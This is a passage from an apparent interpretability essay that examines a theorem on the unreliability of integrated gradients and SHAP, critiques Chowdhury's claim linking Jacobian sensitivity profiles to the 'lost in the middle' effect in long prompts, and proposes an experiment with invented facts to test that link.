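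The theorem concerns using such a score to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an input, such as whether the output rises or falls with a given feature. In the worst case, any decision rule based on the score is no better than guessing, because its lowest true positive rate across all possible models is no higher than its highest false positive rate.

A model $f$ with one input shows why. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1, then by completeness the score equals $f(1) - f(0)$. If $f$ is zero at both points but has a slope of 10 at 1, the score is 0 even though the output is very sensitive there. If $f(0) = 0$, $f(1) = 1$ and $f$ is flat around 1, the score is 1 even though small changes have no effect. The general proof likewise keeps the behaviour near the input fixed and changes the model further away to give the score any desired value.

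The theorem requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models flexible enough to allow the adjustment. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, deletion, attention blocking or activation swapping, because none of these is complete in general.

Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the gradient always shows whether a small enough change to an input matters. That is correct if "small enough" can depend on the model. But their formal statement fixes one distance for a whole class of models, and it fails if the class contains a function that is flat at the input and rises steeply just within that distance. The guarantee also doesn't cover replacing one word with another, because that is not a small change.

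In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods did better on some of the tabular data but not on images. None of the models was a language model. Integrated gradients did better in Jantsch and colleagues' tests, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. Those tests measure what happens when tokens go to zero, far from the actual input, while the theorem covers what happens near it.

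Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so it is possible to try every replacement for a token. For one token in Qwen2, this would take about 152,000 forward passes and show exactly how the prediction depends on that token when the rest of the prompt is fixed.

### From a U-shaped profile to a neglected middle

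People most often infer use from sensitivity when they discuss long prompts. In *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and others, 2023), models answered questions from a set of documents, only one of which was relevant. According to Chowdhury's summary, accuracy was high when that document came near the start or end and much lower when it was in the middle, with severe drops for GPT-3.5 and Claude. Sensitivity profiles often have the same U shape, but this similarity alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

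Chowdhury's paper is inconsistent on this question. An early paragraph says the paper does not claim "that the Jacobian norm directly measures retrieval accuracy". A later section concludes from the theory of that norm that "exact retrieval from the middle context remains structurally hostile under standard pretraining objectives". This conclusion depends on the link between the norm and retrieval accuracy that the paper earlier disclaims, and Chowdhury ran no retrieval test that could establish it.

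In Chowdhury's measurements, an untrained model's sensitivity profile already has the U shape, although the model can't retrieve anything from any position. Training deepened the trough in the middle, even though the model's ability to retrieve from there can only have improved. The relative depth of the trough is therefore a poor guide to retrieval, at least when comparing an untrained model with a trained one.

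Chowdhury's prompts also put each question before its truncated document, so they didn't require retrieval at the end. When the question comes last, sensitivity to the relevant sentence may be high even if the average sensitivity at that sentence's position is low.

Position effects on accuracy vary more than a fixed architectural cause would suggest. Rahimi and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which the effect differed between models, context lengths and tasks, with some models favouring only the end of the prompt. The curve for GPT-3.5 is therefore a poor guide to the large models of 2026. Lee and Clark's standard transformer, a small model from 2026, did worst on numbers hidden in the middle of a text, but the texts were longer than those it was trained on. Rahimi and colleagues found lower gradient-based importance in the middle of 50-word windows, which they call consistent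 with *Lost in the Middle*. But a fact in the middle of 50 words is not normally hard to find, so such a dip doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

Low accuracy on long prompts can have other causes, such as distraction by irrelevant passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a model answered HotpotQA questions substantially better when the prompt contained only the two relevant passages, so lower sensitivity to the other passages would have helped.

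The best support for the inference comes from an intervention. Chowdhury reports that Hsieh and others (2024) found a U-shaped attention bias that did not depend on relevance, and that correcting for it significantly improved models' use of the middle of the input. This makes a positional cause more plausible, but the intervention corrected attention weights, and a change in attention doesn't by itself show what happened to the Jacobian.

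To support the inference properly, one could adapt the experiment suggested for document embeddings, placing a fact at different positions in a long prompt and the question at the end. The fact should be invented so that the model can't answer from memory. One should differentiate the right answer's logit minus that of a plausible wrong answer, rather than the right answer's probability, because the probability's gradient almost vanishes when the model has confidently retrieved the fact.

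If low sensitivity causes the failures, accuracy should be higher when the fact is at a position with higher sensitivity, and it should rise where an intervention raises sensitivity, as in the embedding experiment. Among prompts with the fact at the same position, the model should fail more often on those with lower sensitivity. Replacing the fact with another should change the answer least often at the positions with the lowest sensitivity. Models with flatter sensitivity profiles should have flatter accuracy curves. A model that retrieves the fact equally well from every position, despite much lower sensitivity to it at some positions, would be strong evidence against this explanation.
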